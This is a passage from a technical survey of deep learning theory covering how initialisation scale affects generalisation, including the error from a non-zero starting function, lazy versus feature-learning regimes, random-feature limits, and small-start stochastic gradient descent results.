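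Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that drawing random weights until they fit the training data can fail to generalise in wide networks. They studied the recovery of a low-rank matrix from a few linear measurements. Their model writes the unknown matrix as a product of weight matrices of width k, with an activation between them that must be anti-symmetric, meaning h(−z) = −h(z), such as tanh or the identity. For a fixed tolerance on the training loss, as k grows, the probability that weights fitting the training data also have a low test loss approaches the probability for weights drawn without regard to the data. With Gaussian weights, the difference between the two probabilities is of order 1/√k.

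The entries of a product of very wide random matrices become independent Gaussians, so measurements in some directions give no information about the orthogonal directions that make up the test. In the two-layer linear case, gradient descent from very small weights provably recovers the matrix, which sampling cannot do.

Greater depth can improve generalisation. For a linear network with a rank-one target and a prior that rescales the product of the weight matrices to unit norm, the probability that a draw that fits the training data fails on the test data is of order 1/depth. Products of many random matrices are close to rank one, so this prior already favours matrices like the target.

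ReLU is not anti-symmetric, so the independence argument does not hold for it. Two orthogonal inputs give uncorrelated outputs in a wide random tanh network, but in a ReLU network without biases the correlation is 1/π ≈ 0.32, because ReLU outputs have a positive mean. Images are far from orthogonal, so their outputs are even more strongly correlated, and fitting one image gives information about others. The theorem therefore does not contradict the function-space bounds. In experiments on 5 × 5 matrices with 15 measurements, guess and check with leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs, also fell to chance as the width grew. With ReLU itself, random draws that fit the measurements were too rare to find.

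Experiments on image classifiers have given conflicting results, as Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) describe in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples and found that guess and check did worse than stochastic gradient descent. Yang and colleagues used density estimates on larger training sets and found that typical weights that fit the data often did as well as trained ones.

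Pakman and colleagues tested intermediate training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They used small convolutional networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, and a sampling method from statistical physics that estimates how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. The advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. This suggests that the prior's bias matters more with more data, but the networks had at most about 152,000 weights, and their starting distribution was not Gaussian.

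## The error left by a non-zero starting function

The function-space bounds treat the random function of an untrained network as a prior, but ordinary training also starts from one draw of that function. Part of the draw remains after training and adds error on new inputs. Arora and colleagues kept this part small by requiring κ to be at most of order λ0δ/n. For larger κ, the lazy regime gives an exact formula for the remaining part.

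### What an untrained network computes

In the infinite-width limit, the starting function f0 is a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Each value has variance κ²/2. Neal first showed the Gaussian process limit in 1996 for networks with one hidden layer, according to *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (2026). *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) proves that, for fully connected networks, the gap between the output's distribution at a single input and its Gaussian limit shrinks like one over the square root of the width.

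For two unit inputs at angle θ, the covariance of the starting outputs is

κ² [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / (2π).

The correlation is 0.995 at 0.1 radians and 0.61 at 60°.

Lazy training corrects this random function only near the data. Suppose there is a single training input x. Fitting its label changes the output at another input x′ by H∞(x′, x)/H∞(x, x) = cos θ (π − θ)/π times the change at x, where θ is the angle between the two inputs. After training, about 1% of the starting function's variance at x′ is left if θ is 0.1 radians, about 71% if θ is 60°, and all of it if θ is a right angle.

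### Starting from f0 is the same as learning f* − f0

Suppose that each label is y_i = f*(x_i) plus noise, where f* is the target function. The excess risk is then the mean squared difference between the trained network's function and f* on new inputs. Let K be the fixed kernel of lazy training, K(X,X) its matrix of values on the training inputs, and K(x,X) the row of its values between a new input x and the training inputs. After training for time t, the network computes

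f_t(x) = f0(x) + K(x,X) (I − e^(−tK(X,X))) K(X,X)⁻¹ (y − f0(X)).

Everything after f0(x) is what a network starting from zero would learn from the labels y − f0(X). Those labels are the values of f* − f0 at the training inputs, plus the same noise. If g_t is the function learned from a zero start, then f_t = f0 + g_t, and so

f_t − f* = g_t − (f* − f0).

The two errors agree at every input, so the excess risks are equal. Chen, Li and Lin (2024), in *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization*, use this equivalence at every stopping time. They also show that a sufficiently wide ReLU network of any depth stays close to the kernel formula at all inputs and times, so the result carries over to real networks as the width grows. They do not give an explicit width, and in their proof the kernel approaches its limit at a rate of only m^(−1/12), up to a logarithmic factor. At that rate, a tenfold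 gain in accuracy takes 10¹² times as many neurons.

In *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019) had already found the form of this error when training runs to convergence. The final function is the fit from a zero start plus the starting function f0, minus the same kernel's fit to the values of f0 on the training inputs. The error is therefore the part of f0 that the kernel cannot reconstruct from those values.

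The error left by a non-zero starting function f0 raises the expected excess risk by its mean square, compared with starting from zero. Reversing all the output signs a_r turns f0 into −f0 and leaves the kernel unchanged. Both sets of signs are equally likely, so the cross term between the leftover error and the other errors averages to zero.

The leftover is also linear in the starting function f0, so at any fixed stopping time, multiplying f0 by c multiplies the leftover by c and its contribution to the risk by c². For the network with fixed output signs, the kernel at the start does not depend on κ, so this contribution is proportional to κ².

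### Why the error falls so slowly

How fast the error left by f0 shrinks with more data depends on how rough f0 is compared with the functions the kernel learns easily. Gradient descent first fits the kernel's eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues, as it does with the eigenvectors of H∞. Let λ_i now be the i-th eigenvalue of the kernel itself, and let c_i be the coefficients of a function written as a sum of eigenfunctions. The function's smoothness index is the supremum of the values of s for which Σ c_i²/λ_i^s is finite. This index is twice the β in the earlier rates for early stopping, and functions with an index above 1 belong to the kernel's function space.

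For ReLU networks, λ_i falls like i^(−(d+1)/d). The coefficients of the starting function are independent Gaussians whose variance falls like i^(−(d+3)/d). The sum for f0 then behaves like

Σ i^(−(d+3)/d + s(d+1)/d),

which is finite only if s is below 3/(d+1). Chen, Li and Lin prove that the starting function has exactly this index with probability 1. From d = 2 upwards it lies outside the kernel's function space, and in high dimension it is extremely rough by this measure. Subtracting it from a smooth target gives a function that is just as rough.

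Here d is the dimension of the region that the inputs fill. For inputs of unit length, this region is a sphere with one dimension fewer, so d − 1 replaces d.

The error rate follows from a trade-off in when to stop training. Suppose training stops after fitting about k eigenfunctions. The part of f0 that remains contributes an error equal to the sum of the variances beyond k, which is of order k^(−3/d). Fitting k coefficients to noisy labels adds an error of order k/n. These two errors are of the same order when k is of order n^(d/(d+3)), which gives a total error of order n^(−3/(d+3)).

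Chen, Li and Lin prove this rate as an upper bound, up to an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent, for every target whose index is at least 3/(d+1). They also prove a matching lower bound for inputs spread evenly over a sphere and noisy labels, which holds for any stopping time that grows with n. If the target is rougher than f0, its roughness sets the rate and the starting function does not change the exponent.

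The next table compares these exponents with those for a zero start and a target of index 1, where the error falls like n^(−(d+1)/(2d+1)).

| d | Index of the starting function | Exponent, standard start | Exponent, zero start | More data needed to halve the error, standard start | The same, zero start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.545 | 6.3 times | 3.6 times |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.231 | 0.524 | 20 times | 3.8 times |
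| 784 | 0.0038 | 0.0038 | 0.500 | 10⁷⁹ times | 4.0 times |

The very poor rate in the last row holds only for fixed d and sufficiently large n, and in 784 dimensions no dataset is large enough. Expanding the covariance formula in powers of cos θ shows that, for unit inputs spread evenly in that many dimensions, constant and linear functions account for about 82% of the variance of f0, quadratic functions for another 16%, and rougher functions for only about 2%. The constant and linear parts together have 785 coefficients, so ten thousand examples remove most of both. At κ = 1 the remaining error has a mean square of about 0.09, so a typical error is 0.3 when the labels are ±1. It stays near that level until n approaches the number of quadratic coefficients, about 300,000. An error of 0.3 matters for regression, but it rarely changes the sign of a prediction that is otherwise accurate.

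A small κ further reduces the error from the non-zero starting function, without changing the exponent. At κ = 0.01, the value in Arora and colleagues' experiments, this error is 10,000 times smaller than at κ = 1. For d = 10 and a target of index 1, with all constants set to 1, it exceeds the error of a network that starts from the zero function only beyond about 3 × 10¹⁰ examples.

### Tests on artificial data and images

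Chen, Li and Lin compared standard initialisation with a mirrored one, which makes the starting function exactly zero. They drew Gaussian inputs with d = 5 or d = 10 coordinates and scaled them to unit length. The target was the square of the sum of the coordinates, with noise of standard deviation 0.2. The networks had one hidden layer of m = 20n neurons and trained for 10n epochs. They recorded the lowest test error in each run, to imitate ideal early stopping, and averaged it over 20 trials.

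On a log-log plot, the error fell along a straight line in n for both starts, and more steeply for the mirrored one, which agrees with the theory in direction. The target suits the comparison well because a quadratic polynomial is about as smooth as a target can be, so the standard start should do worst here relative to the mirrored one. With unit-length inputs, the predicted exponents for the standard start are 3/7 and 1/4.

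Chen, Li and Lin also estimated the smoothness index of the labels in three image datasets. For each dataset, they expanded the labels of 3,000 images in the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix of a one-hidden-layer network and measured how quickly the squared coefficients decay. The second column lists their estimates, and the last two columns come from putting these estimates into their formulas.

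| Dataset | Estimated index of the labels | Index of the starting function | Exponent, zero start | Exponent, standard start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.40 | 0.0038 | 0.29 | 0.0038 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.0038 | 0.18 | 0.0038 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.09 | 0.0010 | 0.083 | 0.0010 |

The image labels are much smoother than the starting function f0, so kernel theory predicts that networks with standard starts should learn poorly from images, yet they do learn. Chen, Li and Lin conclude that mirrored starts are better and that kernel theory may not fully explain why real networks perform so well.

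The second conclusion is plausible, but this contradiction is weak evidence for it. The formula 3/(d+1) assumes the inputs fill all d dimensions with a density bounded above and below, while natural images occupy a small part of pixel space. A fairer comparison would estimate the index of a random network's outputs on the same 3,000 images. The rate also describes sample sizes far beyond any image dataset, as the calculation for 784 dimensions shows, and it concerns squared error, not classification.

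### Four ways to remove the starting function

Zhang and colleagues start two copies of a network with identical weights and output their difference divided by √2, so the starting function is zero. The starting kernel is the average of the copies' identical kernels, so it is the same as for a single copy. The copies separate during training because they enter the output with opposite signs. With one hidden layer, this is a paired start like that of Munteanu and colleagues.

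Copying leaves a network of m neurons with only m/2 independent ones, which makes the random error in its starting kernel about √2 times as large. In a deep network, the kernel also depends on where the copying begins. An older "doubling trick" by Chizat and Bach duplicates only the neurons of the last hidden layer. Both duplicates then receive the same signal from the layers below, and their effects on the gradients of those layers cancel. Zhang and colleagues show that the kernel of the last two layers doubles while the kernel of all earlier layers vanishes.

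Proofs now commonly assume mirroring. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) uses it for a two-layer ReLU network. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* uses a symmetric initialisation that leaves only the last layer's part of the kernel, but shows that the kernel concentrates around its limit just as well without the symmetry. The main use of mirroring is therefore to remove the starting function.

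Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on ReLU networks with deliberately large initial weights. They first fitted ten points of sin(4x) using two hidden layers of 5,000 neurons and weights at 10 times a standard scale. The ordinary network passed through the points but oscillated between them, and their formula predicted its final output accurately. Both mirroring and the doubling trick gave a flatter curve. On Boston house prices, with 400 training examples, 100,000 neurons and weights at 5 times the standard scale, mirroring gave a much lower test error. The large weights make the starting function roughly 1,000 times its usual size in the first experiment and 25 times in the second, so the size of the improvement does not carry over to standard initial weights. Mirroring also helped in a less artificial setting. With it, a network with four hidden layers of 400 neurons, trained on MNIST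 with the cross-entropy loss, reached over 90% training and test accuracy after one epoch.

**Subtracting f0.** One can instead keep a copy of the starting weights and train the difference f(x) − f0(x). Subtracting a fixed function leaves the gradients of the output with respect to the weights unchanged. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2025), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, point out that this doubles the memory for weights and adds a forward pass through the starting network, but no extra backward pass. It takes less computation than training two networks. Setting the output weights to zero may be simpler, but the hidden layers would then contribute nothing to the starting kernel, because the gradients of the hidden weights are proportional to the output weights.

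Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues also add a chosen function m(x) to the difference. By the equivalence above, the network then has to learn only f* − m, which may be simpler than f*. They tested this on two regression tasks that share the component sin x but differ in their higher frequencies, using a network trained on the first task as m for the second. This gave a lower test error at every sample size, with the largest gain at 20 examples or fewer. A starting function that resembles the target therefore helps, unlike a random one, which is harmful. Their theorem assumes an activation whose slope changes smoothly, which excludes ReLU, and the networks in this test used Softplus.

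**Reducing κ** needs no extra memory or computation, but the width the proofs require grows like 1/κ². If the weights in both layers start small, the kernel shrinks and training slows down. Zhang and colleagues note that zero weights are a saddle point of the loss, and that training started too close to it leaves the regime the kernel describes.

**Averaging several networks.** The starting functions of N independent networks partly cancel, so averaging the networks makes the mean square of the leftover N times smaller. The average of twenty networks at κ = 1 has the same mean-square leftover as one network at κ ≈ 0.22, and averaging doesn't make the gates less stable. It requires N training runs, and N forward passes for every prediction.

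Experiments confirm that averaging helps lazy networks, though not always because it reduces f0. In *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* (2022), averaging 20 networks substantially improved lazy ones, and most of the variance in the results came from the random initialisation. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) found that averaged lazy networks beat averaged networks whose features had changed during training. It attributes the fluctuations between lazy networks to the starting kernel, which has random variations of order 1/√width. Mirroring and subtraction remove f0 completely but leave the error from the kernel, while averaging reduces both.

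| Remedy | Contribution of the starting function to the risk | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored copies | Zero | Half as many independent neurons |
| Subtracting f0 | Zero | A stored copy of the weights and a second forward pass |
| Smaller κ | Proportional to κ² | Sufficient width grows like 1/κ² |
| Averaging N networks | Divided by N | N training runs and N forward passes |

### Experiments with large starting weights

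Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur (2020) gave the clearest early demonstration that the starting scale alone can destroy generalisation, in *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization*. They trained two-layer networks wide enough to fit the training set perfectly on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, using stochastic gradient descent without weight decay or other explicit regularisation. They varied only the standard deviation σ of the Gaussian hidden weights.

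With a sine activation, test accuracy fell to chance as σ grew, while training accuracy stayed perfect. The main cause is the change in the kernel, not the starting function. Mehta and colleagues prove that the average inner product of the hidden vectors of two inputs x and x′ is at most m·exp(−σ²‖x − x′‖²/2). When σ‖x − x′‖ reaches 3, the bound is about 1% of m. Inputs this far apart have nearly orthogonal hidden vectors, so fitting one example gives almost no information about the others.

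ReLU networks also generalised worse as σ grew, but the drop was smaller and levelled off. Scaling the hidden weights of a ReLU network only scales its output, so Mehta and colleagues looked for the cause in the loss function. Under the squared loss, the gradient with respect to the output is f(x) − y. When the starting output is large, this gradient consists mostly of f0(x), which is random and unrelated to the label. This is the same error as in the kernel formula, where training mostly goes towards cancelling f0.

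The damage can level off as the outputs are scaled up, and the hinge loss is an example. It penalises an example until the correct class leads by a margin Δ. Multiplying all outputs by α has the same effect as using a margin of Δ/α and multiplying the loss by α. For large α the margin is practically zero, so further scaling changes little. Softmax cross-entropy behaves similarly, since at a large scale an example produces a gradient only if the network classifies it wrongly. Mehta and colleagues suggest scaling the loss along with the network, by raising the softmax temperature, the hinge margin or the size of the target labels.

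They also measured how well the gradients of examples from the same class align. This alignment fell along with test accuracy as σ grew, and it also tracked differences between architectures.

Later experiments found that large starting weights can delay generalisation instead of preventing it. In this delay, called grokking, test accuracy rises long after the network has fitted its training set. *Omnigrok* (2022) produced grokking on ordinary datasets by enlarging the starting weights. Weights at six times the standard scale gave a weak version of the delay with 1,000 training examples on one dataset, and three times the standard scale was enough with 200 examples on another. Standard weights produced no delay. Larger training sets reduced or removed the delay, as one would expect if more data constrain the starting function at more inputs.

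*A rationale from frequency perspective for grokking in training neural network* (2024) found the same contrast on MNIST, where generalisation was delayed at large starting weights but not at the default scale. It attributes the delay to networks with large weights no longer fitting the slowly varying parts of the target first. However, the networks with large weights were trained with Adam and the default ones with stochastic gradient descent, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the starting weights. In the lazy regime, the error left by f0 is permanent once the network has fitted the labels, so a late improvement in generalisation suggests that the weights eventually moved beyond the region where the linearisation holds.

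The most recent test of starting scale is small. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) compared the predicted and observed model sizes at which grokking begins, using three starting scales (0.5, 1 and 2) and five primes. Only 5 of the 15 combinations gave a usable pair of predicted and observed sizes.

The effect also appears in transformers. *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (2024) trained them on tasks that combine simple operations. With small starting weights, the models learned the four individual operations and could combine them in new ways. At intermediate scales, they learned a separate rule for each of the ten possible pairs of operations. With the largest weights, they memorised individual examples and failed on new examples, even of pairs they had seen in training.

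## Small starting weights and the limits of fixed-kernel bounds

Small starting weights make the network's initial output negligible, but at a fixed width they also take the network out of the lazy regime. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, so the network's output on x can change by 1 only if the numbers w_r · x change by at least 1/√m on average. These numbers have typical size κ before training, so when κ is much smaller than 1/√m, this average change is far larger than the starting values, and most gates can switch.

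The starting kernel does not depend on κ, but when κ is small the kernel changes early in training as ReLU gates switch. H∞ then describes only the beginning of the run, and yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y no longer gives the squared distance the weights move. Arora and colleagues' experiments were already close to the boundary of this regime, near κ = 1/√m, because they used κ = 0.01 with m = 10,000 neurons.

As a rule of thumb, small relative changes in the neurons are enough to fit the labels when the sizes of the neurons' separate contributions to the output before training add up to a sum that is large compared with the labels. Under root-width scaling this sum is of order κ√m, which stays of order 1 at every width for fan-out He weights and grows like √(m/d) for fan-in weights.

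### The lazy-training criterion

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, made this comparison precise for any smooth model. Let h(w) be the vector of predictions at weights w, Dh its matrix of first derivatives, D²h its second derivatives and F the loss. One gradient step of size η from w₀ lowers the loss by a fraction of about η‖∇F‖²/F. It changes Dh by a fraction of at most η‖∇F‖ ‖D²h‖/‖Dh‖. Training is lazy when the loss falls by a much larger fraction than Dh changes. For the squared error, a sufficient condition is that

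Λ = ‖h(w₀) − y‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖²

is much smaller than 1.

Multiplying the output by α multiplies both derivatives by α, so Λ becomes (1/α) ‖αh(w₀) − y‖ · ‖D²h‖/‖Dh‖². This falls like 1/α if the starting outputs are zero. Otherwise it levels off at ‖h(w₀)‖ · ‖D²h‖/‖Dh‖², because the network has to cancel a starting function that grows with α. Scaling the starting weights of a ReLU network by c has the same effect as scaling its output by c when only the hidden layer trains, and by c² when both layers do.

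The effect of width depends on the factor g(m) in front of the sum over the m neurons. Chizat and colleagues show that the expected value of Λ is at most of order 1/√m + 1/(m·g(m)). Both terms vanish as the network widens if g = 1/√m, but the second stays of order 1 if g = 1/m, so even an infinitely wide network can then change its features.

They also bound the gap between the network and its linearisation. After K steps, the gap relative to the starting error is at most of order K²Λ, so Λ = 0.01 guarantees closeness only for fewer than about ten steps. Another of their theorems holds for the whole run, but it requires the smallest singular value of Dh to be positive, a condition similar to λ0 > 0. Both results assume that Dh changes smoothly, which excludes ReLU, so ReLU networks still need the gate-counting proofs.

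### Experiments on both sides of the transition

Chizat and colleagues trained both layers of two-layer ReLU networks together on labels from a "teacher" network with three hidden neurons. In two dimensions, neurons with small starting weights turned towards the teacher's three directions, while those with large starting weights barely moved, although the network still fitted the data. In 100 dimensions, with 1,000 examples and 50 neurons in mirrored pairs, the test loss rose with the scale of the starting weights until it reached the loss of the linearised model. When the network's output was scaled by 1/√m, where m is the width, the test loss was high as the width grew, but with 1/m it stayed close to zero.

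They then trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, subtracting its output at initialisation and multiplying the result by factors from 1 to 10⁷. With larger factors, accuracy fell and then levelled off as the gates froze. With wider networks, the ordinary versions reached 89.7% and 91.0% test accuracy, and the linearised versions only 61.7% and 56.7%. Linear methods with random features had reached 84.2%. However, the linearised networks fitted only 61% and 55% of the training images because their kernels were poorly conditioned. The gap therefore partly reflects unfinished training as well as worse features.

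### A model in which the starting scale selects the solution

*Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) solves a simple case exactly. The model is a linear predictor β · x with coefficients β_i = g_i² − h_i², and gradient descent with very small steps trains the weights g_i and h_i. All the weights start at the same value s, so the starting function is zero. There are fewer examples than coefficients, so many vectors β fit the data perfectly.

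The gradient of each weight is proportional to the weight itself, so the weights grow or shrink exponentially. When g_i grows by some factor, h_i shrinks by the same factor. At the end of training, β_i = 2s² sinh(z_i), where z_i is a weighted sum of the i-th coordinates of the training inputs, with one weight per example. Solving for z_i gives arcsinh(β_i/(2s²)). By the method of Lagrange multipliers, the final β is therefore the one that fits the data and minimises

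Q(β) = s² Σ_i φ(β_i/s²), with φ(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

For small z, φ(z) is about z²/4, so a large s selects the fit with the smallest sum of squares. For large z, φ(z) is about |z| ln|z|, so a tiny s selects approximately the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to have many zero coefficients.

With a single training input (1, 2) and label 2, every β with β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 fits the data. Among these, (0.4, 0.8) has the smallest sum of squares and (0, 1) has the smallest sum of absolute values. Training ends at about (0.39, 0.80) for s = 1, (0.10, 0.95) for s = 0.1 and (0.01, 0.995) for s = 0.01. If the input is instead (0.9, 1) with label 1, the two coordinates are almost equally useful, so the solution approaches (0, 1) much more slowly as s shrinks. The first coefficient shrinks like s^0.2 and reaches 0.01 only at s = 10⁻¹⁰.

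This slow change is typical of the model. Woodworth and colleagues prove that a polynomially large s is enough to approximate the fit with the smallest sum of squares, but some problems need an exponentially small s to approximate the sparse fit. If each coefficient is a difference of cubes or higher powers, as in a deeper network, a polynomially small s is enough to approximate the sparse fit.

The starting scale can determine whether the model generalises. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian and the true β has only r non-zero coefficients out of d. The sparse fit and the fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients both have zero training error, but the sparse fit needs on the order of r log d examples to generalise, while the other needs on the order of d. For r = 5 and d = 1,000, this is about 35 and 1,000 examples, ignoring constants.

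The model also shows a limit to explanations based on distance from initialisation. Among the weights that fit the data, those closest to the start give a different β from the one training reaches. The β from the closest weights approaches the sparse fit at polynomially small s. A bound based on distance remains valid, but outside the lazy regime training need not end at the nearest weights that fit.

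For wider models, Woodworth and colleagues studied products UVᵀ, where U and V each have k columns and Gaussian starting entries of standard deviation κ. The transition occurred around κ²k = 1. When they trained on 60 entries of a rank-one 10 × 10 matrix, the model recovered the missing entries if κ²k was well below 1, but left them at their starting values if it was well above 1.

They found the same pattern in ReLU networks. With 5,000 hidden neurons on MNIST, the test error was about 1.4% for starting weights up to twice the He scale and about 2.4% at 50 times the He scale or more. A network with a frozen hidden layer had an error of 2.7%. The standard He scale was therefore just outside the kernel regime. They suggest this is a good compromise, because smaller weights start closer to the saddle point at zero and train slowly.

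According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), the regime of an infinitely wide network depends jointly on the scale of the starting weights, the learning rate and the width. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reports that at even smaller scales, wide networks often learn the components of a task one after another.

### What fixed features cannot learn

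Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, proved that fixed features can be very inefficient. They consider predictors Σ_i u_i f_i(x) whose r features come from a distribution that does not depend on the target, with training choosing only the coefficients u_i. This covers a hidden layer frozen at its random initialisation, the frozen-gate model of lazy training, and kernel methods.

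The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors in d dimensions, and the target is a single neuron ReLU(w* · x + b*), where w* has length d³ and |b*| is at most 6d⁴ + 1. For some such target, if the mean squared error is at most 1/50, then with high probability

r · max|u_i| ≥ e^(cd) / (200 d⁴)

for a constant c > 0. Either the number of features or the size of the coefficients must be exponential in d.

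The proof sums about 6d² neurons that share one direction but have different offsets, so that they form a wave that rises and falls many times along that direction. If the direction is random, the wave has an exponentially small average correlation with any fixed function. Features drawn in advance therefore cannot approximate the wave unless there are exponentially many of them or their coefficients are exponentially large. If they could approximate every neuron in the sum, they could approximate the wave, so under the same limits there is at least one neuron they cannot approximate.

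The theorem concerns very high accuracy. Dividing the target and the predictor by d³ turns w* into a vector of length 1 and the permitted squared error into 1/(50d⁶), which is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ at d = 100. Fixed features may still learn such a neuron roughly, but no valid lazy-regime guarantee can ensure this accuracy at manageable sizes. Gradient descent on a single ReLU neuron can learn the target efficiently from Gaussian inputs, at least in existing proofs, which usually leave out the offset.

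Many fixed features are needed to learn even a linear target w* · x, where w* has length 1. Yehudai and Shamir show that, with at most d/2 random linear features in input dimension d, the squared error is at least ¼ with high probability, because much of w* lies outside the space that the features span. A ReLU network whose hidden weights can change direction needs only two neurons to represent the target, since t = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t).

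Trained features can also reduce the number of examples needed. *Dataset Distillation Efficiently Encodes Low-Dimensional Representations from Gradient-Based Learning of Non-Linear Tasks* (2026) quotes a result by Damian and colleagues (2022) for targets that depend on only a few directions of a d-dimensional input. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number of examples needed for error ε is the largest of d², d/ε and 1/ε⁴, which is 10,000 for d = 100 and ε = 0.1. For the fourth power of a linear function, the fixed-kernel guarantee of Arora and colleagues needs on the order of d⁴ examples, or 100 million for the same d.

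### Stochastic gradient descent from a very small start

Proofs that features adapt often use special procedures, such as training one layer at a time. Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, analysed plain stochastic gradient descent on both layers, with one example per step and no weight decay. The network is

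f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_j a_j ReLU(w_j · x),

the inputs are standard Gaussian vectors, and the target is linear, y = βθ · x, with θ of length 1 and β > 0.

The initial weights must be very small, and they must shrink as the target accuracy ε gets smaller. Each |a_j| and each ‖w_j‖ lies between √p₀ and 1.25√p₀, where p₀ is a constant times βε⁴/√m. With β = 1, ε = 0.1, m = 10,000 and the constant set to 1, each hidden weight vector has length about 0.001. At d = 100 this means κ ≈ 10⁻⁴, about 1,400 times smaller than fan-in He weights. At least a quarter of the neurons must have positive output weights and at least a quarter must have negative ones, and no neuron may start more than 120° from the direction it has to reach. Random initialisation meets both conditions with high probability when m and d are large enough.

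With high probability, training then turns every neuron to within order ε log(1/ε) of θ if its output weight is positive, and of −θ if it is negative. The root-mean-square error on new inputs is of order βε. Training uses on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, up to powers of log(1/ε), and this number does not depend on m. The number of steps depends only logarithmically on m.

At first the outputs are almost zero, so the errors are simply the labels with their signs reversed. For a Gaussian x and any non-zero w,

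E[ (θ · x) x · 1{w · x > 0} ] = θ/2.

The average pull on a neuron is therefore along ±θ, whatever its current gates are. Let A be the size of its output weight and B the component of its hidden weights w_j along the pull. Each grows at a rate proportional to the other, so A + B grows exponentially while A − B decays. The part of w_j orthogonal to θ hardly changes, so the component along θ soon dominates. Once the neurons are large enough to fit the labels, those with the same output sign stabilise each other's directions. Neurons with opposite signs hardly interact, because they are active on nearly opposite halves of the input space.

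The kernel changes completely during this process. In high dimensions a random starting direction is nearly orthogonal to θ, so each gate ends in its starting state on only about half of all inputs, the fraction expected by chance.

The loss alone does not force this alignment. With four or more neurons there are infinitely many other perfect fits, because a pair of opposite neurons in any direction computes a linear function, and several pairs can add up to the target. Stochastic gradient descent would stay at any of these fits if it started there. Tsikouras and colleagues prove that the aligned fits have the smallest possible path norm measured from the origin, (1/√m) Σ_j |a_j| ‖w_j‖, which is 2β. Because the starting weights are so small, this norm nearly equals the path norm measured from W(0), so the older width-free bound for networks near the origin applies. For inputs of length about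 √d, that bound gives a gap of order β√(d/n), which falls to βε when n is of order d/ε².

Many neurons can share each direction, and their starting weights determine how much each one contributes. A neuron's share of the total for its output sign is approximately proportional to G², where G is the average of the starting values of A and B. If both layers start at the same size, a neuron that starts in the right direction ends with four times the share of one that starts at a right angle to it. The learned function does not depend on how the total is divided among the neurons.

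Experiments agree with the theory. In a run with 1,000 neurons in two dimensions, the largest angle first fell below 0.05 radians at step 3,540, and the loss fell below 10⁻⁶ at step 6,440. In 20 dimensions, over 20 runs at each of the widths 4, 16 and 64, the correlation between the logarithms of the predicted and final shares was at least 0.948.

The target is deliberately easy. Without label noise, least squares recovers it exactly from d examples. Larger starting weights and richer targets remain open.

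### Other results for small and balanced starts

If the network has exactly two neurons, with output weights of opposite sign, the starting scale need not shrink with ε. Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026) prove in *When Both Layers Learn* that gradient descent then converges to the same kind of linear target from a number of examples proportional to d, as long as the starting scale is below a fixed constant. With a larger starting scale, training can fail because both neurons end up pointing the same way, for example computing ReLU(2v · x) − ReLU(v · x) for the target v · x. This output is correct on half of the inputs and zero on the other half, and the gradient vanishes. In their experiments, the two-neuron network also gets stuck if both output weights start with the same sign, which happens half the time with random signs.

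*Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024) covers networks of any width under a restricted data model. From a small random start, with more than about d³ log d examples, the network learns approximately the least-squares solution and does not memorise the training set, even if it has extra neurons.

*How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies one or two neurons with fixed output signs, trained on n examples whose input dimension d is at least of order n². The set of examples that activate each neuron soon stops changing. For inputs spread evenly over all directions, the final weights are at a distance of order √(n/d) from the fit with the smallest norm. The labels can be arbitrary, so the result describes the training path and implies nothing about test error.

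| Source | Setting | Examples needed for a guarantee on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Tsikouras and colleagues | Any width, linear target, scale shrinking with ε | Order d/ε², up to logarithms |
| Tinaz and colleagues | Two neurons, linear target, fixed small scale | Order d |
| *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* | Any width, restricted data, small scale | Order d³ log d, to approach least squares |
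| Lai and colleagues | One or two neurons, arbitrary labels | No guarantee |

The balance between layers matters as well as the overall scale. Under gradient flow, a ReLU neuron keeps the difference a_j² − ‖w_j‖² constant, so a neuron whose input and output weights start at equal size stays balanced. *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting* (2026) chooses the output weights to suit this kind of analysis, so that one scale factor controls how strongly the features change. For unbalanced starts, *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training varies continuously between lazy training and feature learning, depending on the relative and absolute scales of the layers. Neither set-up gives a sample size by itself.

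### Weight decay

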